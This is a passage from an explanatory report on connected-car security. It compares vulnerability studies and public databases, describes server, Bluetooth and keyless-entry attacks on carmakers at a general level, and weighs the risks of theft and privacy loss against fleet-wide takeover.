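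The researchers do not count brakes and steering separately, so any flaws there would be among the 46 in the fourth row. That number is small partly because the competitions were short and the prizes were modest. Two weeks is long enough to probe a website, and the teams found 243 of the 245 cloud flaws by penetration testing (simulated attacks on a running system). To study a control unit, they usually had to extract its software and work out what it did. Miller and Valasek needed a year to get from the Jeep's touchscreen to its driving functions. The prizes totaled just over $340,000, or about $520 per flaw on average, which would hardly pay for that much work.

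For the same reason, the number of flaws per car is a poor measure of its security. The 36 Level 2 models averaged 11.6 flaws and the six Level 3 models averaged 5.3. The researchers suggest this is because Level 2 cars have more complicated infotainment systems, but the result could also depend on which cars the teams found easiest to attack.

Many of the flaws were basic. Seventy-five involved weak passwords, and some cars still contained flaws for which fixes had existed since 2017. This reflects poorly on the industry's habits, but it also means that manufacturers could remove many of the flaws with existing methods.

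### How many of the flaws threaten the driving functions

Wang and colleagues labelled 247 of the flaws (38.06 percent) as able to lead to "control hijacking", which they define as unauthorised control of critical functions such as steering or braking. Taken literally, this would mean that more than a third of the flaws could cause a crash.

Their breakdown by location casts doubt on that reading. Its entries add up to 151 hijacking flaws in infotainment systems, 31 in phone apps, 24 in networks, 24 in telematics units and only 17 in the group that contains driver assistance and gateways. Someone who takes over an infotainment system controls the screen, but still has to get through the gateway and past the checks in the steering or brake unit. The hijacking label describes where an attack could lead if nothing else stopped it. The researchers don't report how many teams made a car brake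 or steer.

Ten of the flaws, or 1.54 percent, carry the narrower label "driving accident". Five of them let an attacker falsify the car's satellite position, and the researchers rated these as low risk. The other five let an attacker install software on a control unit, and the researchers rated these as medium risk at most. Some of the flaws closest to a crash therefore received the lowest ratings, although a safety engineer would want to examine them first.

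Nine flaws were rated critical, mainly because they affected every car of a brand or model, or more than 300,000 vehicles. Four were in cloud platforms, three in radio systems, one in an infotainment system and one in a telematics unit. More than half of all the flaws were rated low.

### What the public databases contain

Other researchers count entries in the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of reported software flaws. In *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities*, Basu and Staron (2025) searched it for car-related words, removed false matches by hand, and found 1,663 flaws from 2018 to September 2024. About 61 percent were in chips and the software built into them, while 59 (under 4 percent) were in control units.

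The chip figures peaked at 334 in 2019, when the database received many reports about Qualcomm chips, and fell to 22 in 2023 and one in the first nine months of 2024. They probably reflect how chip companies report and describe their flaws, because chips can't have become that much safer in five years. *Uppkopplade bilar öppnar dörren för hackare* (Delaryd, 2026), a Swedish article on the later work, reports that the researchers found that chipmakers differ in how openly they disclose flaws. A company that publishes every flaw it finds will look worse in such a count than one that publishes none.

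In a paper published in September 2026, Basu, Staron and three colleagues studied 413 flaws reported between January 2022 and September 2024. Öz reports that 36.2 percent were in external applications, 23.5 percent in chips and embedded software, and 14.8 percent in telematics. The University of Gothenburg's *Your car's weakest spot may not be in the car* presents this as a shift from the car's own computers to the apps and cloud services around it. Nordqvist's *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* (2026) reports that the share in apps, websites and cloud services was nearly three times the share from 2010 to 2019.

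The shift toward flaws in external applications is probably real, because their number rose as well as their share. Basu and Staron's yearly figures show 64 such flaws in the four years to 2021 and 168 in the next two years and nine months. But the category includes software for car rental firms, dealerships and insurers, so a flaw in a rental company's booking site can count as an automotive vulnerability even if the site never communicates with a car.

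The totals also depend on what researchers choose to include. For January 2022 to September 2024, the earlier paper's figures add up to 530 flaws and the later paper has 413, although the database and two of the researchers were the same.

| Sample | Period | Flaws | Largest group | What the sample favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitions and direct reports (Wang and colleagues) | January 2023 to April 2024 | 649 | Cloud platforms, 37.8% | Flaws that a skilled team can find in two weeks |
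| US database (Basu and Staron) | 2018 to September 2024 | 1,663 | Chips and embedded software, about 61% | Products whose makers publish flaws and mention cars |
| US database, later paper | January 2022 to September 2024 | 413 | External applications, 36.2% | The same, with fewer chip reports |

Databases probably also miss many flaws in manufacturers' servers. When a company repairs its own server, customers have nothing to install, so the company has less reason to publish an entry. Omitting even one of the flaws described in the next part of this section would make the databases understate the danger, because a single server can reach a whole brand's vehicles.

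Severity ratings are hard to compare too. Nordqvist reports that about 45 percent of the 413 flaws were rated high severity, whereas Wang and colleagues rated about 11 percent of theirs as high or critical. The database's scores measure the damage to the software that contains the flaw, so a flaw that lets an outsider take over a dealership's customer records can score very high without endangering anyone on the road.

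Öz reports that only 17 automotive flaws from the period covered by the 413-flaw paper appeared in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of exploited flaws. The number used against cars may be lower, because phones and cars can share chips and attackers may have used some of the 17 only against phones. It may also be higher, since few manufacturers collect the data that would reveal an intrusion.

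### Access to a whole brand through its servers

On 20 November 2024, Sam Curry and Shubham Shah found a flaw in the website that Subaru's employees use to manage connected cars. Curry reports in *Hacking Subaru* that the flaw gave them access to vehicles and customer accounts in the United States, Canada and Japan. An outsider who knew a customer's number plate, or their surname and postcode, could have started or stopped the car's engine, locked or unlocked its doors, and found its location. The website also showed where the car had been over the past year, to within five metres.

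With permission, the pair unlocked a friend's car, and the friend received no warning. Subaru fixed the flaw about 16 hours after the report. Curry writes that nobody had exploited it maliciously.

In 2026 the same researchers carried out a similar attack on two other carmakers, which they agreed not to name. *Hacking Two Automakers* (Shah and Curry, 2026) describes how they gained control of the servers that handled customer logins. They could then act as any customer whose account those servers managed. This let them locate the car, lock or unlock its doors, and start or stop its engine, just as the owner could with the app. Both companies fixed the flaw within about two hours and replaced the exposed credentials. The servers covered several regions, but the researchers tested the complete attack only on American accounts and cars.

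Shah (2026), in *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world*, describes the Australian part of the case. One carmaker had left an internal administration tool on the public internet, and outsiders could use it to look up an owner's account details from a number plate. The tool couldn't send commands to cars, so the researchers also needed the login servers, and the carmaker had invested heavily in filters to block requests to them. Shah regards the filters as a patch over a system that should not have been reachable from the internet at all. Tom's Hardware also blames basic mistakes, such as administrator credentials that outsiders could read.

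None of these accounts describes control of steering, brakes or acceleration. The closest is control of engine start and stop. The stop command in an owner's app normally ends a remote start while the car is parked, and a well-designed car would refuse it while moving. Curry does not report trying it on a moving Subaru. Safety engineers should want the car itself to refuse the command, because the servers in these cases would have passed it on as genuine.

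A parked car can also be dangerous if someone remotely starts its petrol engine in a closed garage below a bedroom, because carbon monoxide can kill the people asleep above. Apps usually limit how long a remote start lasts, but an attacker could send the command again. The car could guard against this by refusing a second remote start until somebody has opened a door with the key.

The damage from a server attack depends mainly on whether the server can only choose from a short list of commands or can also install software. In the Subaru case and the 2026 case, the researchers gained access to the commands available to the owner. In Kaspersky's audit of a contractor's systems, the servers could put altered software on the telematics unit, which opened a route to the engine and transmission. Keeping the two functions on separate systems with separate logins would stop an intruder in the customer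 service website from altering the software in every car.

Curry doubts that such systems can be made really secure, because employees need broad access to do ordinary work. An employee in one state can look up a customer in another without raising suspicion. Limiting how many cars an account can reach would help more than limiting where those cars are. An account that sent one command a second, each to a different car, could reach 7,200 cars in two hours, but a helpdesk worker might need to reach only 50 in a day. If the server capped every account at 50 cars a day, someone with one stolen login could still harm individuals, but not the whole fleet.

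Data held on servers can also harm people if it leaks, even when no one sends a command to a car. *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot* (gHale, 2026) reports that data from about 800,000 Volkswagen, Audi, Seat and Skoda electric cars had been exposed on the internet for months before the public learned of it in December 2024. The data included precise locations and the owners' home addresses. A group of ethical hackers found the leak after a tip from a whistleblower, and the company closed it before criminals used the data.

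### Devices that the manufacturer did not install

A car may also contain electronics that the carmaker did not design. In July 2026 researchers reported a weakness in Bluetooth devices that dealers had installed. *2 million cars at risk of sneaky Bluetooth hack that unlocks doors* (DeGeurin, 2026) lists Honda, Toyota and Jeep among the affected brands. *Experts warn 2.2 million cars could be at risk of hijacking* (Cawley, 2026) gives a slightly higher figure. The effect in DeGeurin's headline is that the doors unlock, although "hijacking" may suggest that a stranger could steer the car.

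An attacker has to be within Bluetooth range, so this weakness doesn't let one person reach two million cars at once, as a server flaw might. It is more useful to a thief in a car park. The number of affected cars still matters, because a thief who has learned the method can use it on other cars with the same device.

Cybersecurity rules don't cover these devices well. Under UN Regulation 155, a carmaker assesses the vehicle type it submits for approval, which doesn't include devices that dealers add later. The carmaker may not know which of its cars have one, and it can't send an over-the-air update to another company's product. American defect law suits the problem better because it also covers makers of vehicle equipment. However, a flaw that lets a thief unlock a car may not count as a safety defect, and the device's maker may have no record of who now owns the car.

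Safety is a concern if the device is connected to the in-vehicle network, for example to operate the locks. An outsider who could change the device's software would then bypass the gateway. A simple remedy is to give such devices their own wire to the door locks and no connection to the bus.

### Electronic theft

Thieves have the clearest motive to attack ordinary cars. Keyless entry unlocks the doors when the key is nearby, and a relay attack extends the key's signal so that the car responds as though the key were nearby, even if it is in the owner's house. Wang and colleagues confirmed 11 relay flaws in their sample, and a breakdown of their labels shows that 15 flaws in all could lead to unauthorised unlocking. Those 15 are only 2.3 percent of the total, but they include replay flaws in the radio system, some of which the researchers rated critical.

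Drivers can reduce the risk by keeping the key in a pouch that blocks radio signals. Manufacturers can make a key that stops transmitting when it lies still, or one that measures how long the signal takes to travel. A radio signal takes 0.1 microseconds to travel 30 metres, and a relay can't shorten that time, so a car that times the reply precisely enough will detect that the key is too far away.

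Thieves can also connect a device to a locked car's network from outside. Thieves stole the security researcher Ian Tabor's Toyota RAV4 this way in 2022, and the engineer Ken Tindell published an analysis of the theft with him the next year. The device sent a forged message that the car accepted as proof that the key was present. This worked because messages on the CAN bus carry no proof of origin, a weakness that would also let an attacker forge a brake request. Criminals had built the attack into a product that thieves could use without understanding it.

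A hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) does not cover theft, but measures against theft can also improve safety. If a manufacturer adds message authentication codes to keep thieves from forging the key message, it will already have the cryptographic key storage and processing capacity it needs to protect brake requests. Theft gives manufacturers a commercial reason to pay for both, since insurers and customers notice stolen cars but have not had to deal with forged braking.

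### Failures with no attacker

In October 2025 some drivers of Jeep's plug-in hybrid Wrangler lost drive power after installing an over-the-air update. Jeep's owner, Stellantis, withdrew the update and issued a corrected one. Early press reports said the faulty software was meant for the telematics system, which connects the car to outside networks. If so, an error in that system was enough to cut drive power, the same effect as the remote attack that led to the 2015 Jeep recall.

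A car that loses drive on a level motorway at 108 km/h can roll for about 900 metres if air and tyre drag slow it by 0.5 m/s². On a 5 percent climb it would roll about half as far. Most drivers could reach the hard shoulder in that distance, but a driver in a tunnel or on a bridge may have nowhere safe to stop.

UN Regulation 156 requires protection against updates that fail partway through installation, but this doesn't help when an update installs successfully and the new software later turns out to be faulty. Manufacturers can limit the damage by updating a few cars first. If an update caused a failure in one car in 50, about 20 cars in a first batch of 1,000 would fail, and the manufacturer could stop before updating the other 99,000. If it updated all 100,000 at once, about 2,000 would fail.

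An attacker who controlled the update servers would skip the first batch and could make every car fail at the same moment. The Jeeps failed at different times, depending on when their owners installed the update and drove off. If 100,000 cars each spend an hour a day on the road, about 4,200 are moving at any moment. The cars could resist such an attack if they accepted new software only with signatures from two systems that no single employee or intruder controls.

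Power and network failures also stopped robotaxis in traffic in 2025 and 2026. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes asked a remote helper to confirm the situation first, and the power cut caused a surge in these requests.

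This is the queue for remote helpers described earlier. Each car behaved sensibly on its own by stopping and requesting remote help when its confidence was low. The danger came from many cars doing this at once, at junctions that fire engines might need. A HARA rates one vehicle in one situation, so it can miss the danger of a stop that blocks a street only when 50 other cars stop too.

An attacker could try to cause the same result as an outage without breaking into any vehicle, by jamming a mobile network, flooding the remote helpers with requests, or lowering the cars' confidence in what they detect. Engineers can prepare for both outages and such attacks by making each car independent enough to clear a junction before it stops, and by testing the fleet with the helpers disconnected. Outages give security engineers rare direct evidence of how a whole fleet behaves in conditions that no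 company would deliberately create on a public road.

### The record of injuries

As of October 2025, Anufrienko of Kaspersky knew of no real remote attack on a car's brakes or airbag. Researchers in the competitions and database studies measured weaknesses rather than incidents, and they did not count injuries. To show that flaws in connected cars can have serious consequences, Wang and colleagues cite the pedestrian killed by a self-driving Uber car in 2018. No attacker was involved in that death; the car had failed to identify the pedestrian correctly.

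The absence of known crashes caused by remote attacks is evidence that they are rare, since connected cars have been on the road for more than a decade and criminals have attacked hospitals, pipelines and city governments in that time. Yet an investigator might not recognise a remote attack after a crash. A forged brake request on a CAN bus looks like a genuine one, and few cars keep a record that would let anyone tell them apart. An investigator who found sudden braking and no fault would probably blame the driver or the assistance system.

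How reassuring the record is also depends on how attacks would happen. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 million connected cars had each run for ten years, a billion car-years in total, without one injury from a remote takeover. If takeovers struck cars one at a time, the statistical rule used earlier for false alarms, which divides 3 by the number of trials, would put the true injury rate below three per billion car-years, low enough for a driver to ignore.

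If a takeover would affect a manufacturer's whole fleet, the number of cars provides much less evidence. Twenty manufacturers over ten years give only 200 trials, and the same rule allows a rate of up to 1.5 percent per manufacturer per year. Across 20 manufacturers, that would be one fleet-wide attack about every three years. Nobody has reason to think the rate is that high, but ten years without such an attack can't rule it out.

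### Whether theft and privacy matter more than fleet-wide attacks

One view is that theft and the loss of personal data are the real threat, and that concern about remote crashes distracts from them. Most of the counts support this. Wang and colleagues found that 84.13 percent of the flaws they studied could expose private data. Thieves attack cars for profit, whereas somebody who wants to injure a stranger has easier ways to do it. gHale quotes Srijita Basu, who worked on both database studies, as saying that the danger includes someone learning about a driver's life as well as interfering with the car. For a person hiding from a violent former partner, a year of location history may be more dangerous than an attack on the brakes.

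The opposing view is that counting flaws or incidents gives too little weight to rare events that affect a whole fleet. Suppose a manufacturer has a million connected cars, each driven for an hour a day, so about 42,000 are moving at once. If an attacker cut the drive in all of them and one case in 1,000 led to an injury, 42 people would be hurt within minutes. If the attacker could turn the steering instead, one case in ten might lead to an injury, which would mean more than 4,000 people hurt. Emergency services could not cope with the second attack, and no record would include the injuries from either attack until it happened.

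The two estimates differ by a factor of 100, entirely because they assume the car would accept different commands. Anyone who believes that gateways and limits in the steering unit will hold can reasonably expect a fleet-wide attack only to strand cars and block roads, and can put theft and privacy first. But the 2016 Jeep attack got past the car's 5 mph limit, which is a reason to be less confident that such protections will hold.

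Nordqvist points out that a secure login can't replace controls inside the vehicle, and that those controls can't protect data on a server. Manufacturers therefore need both, but they can start with the servers without settling the argument. Either view supports that order, because one weak login exposed both location data and door locks in the Subaru case, and a similar one could expose the update system. After that, the case for spending on limits in the brake and steering units seems stronger than the record of incidents suggests. A manufacturer can compensate the owner of a stolen car and improve the next key, but it would not get to learn from a small version of a fleet-wide attack before facing a full one.
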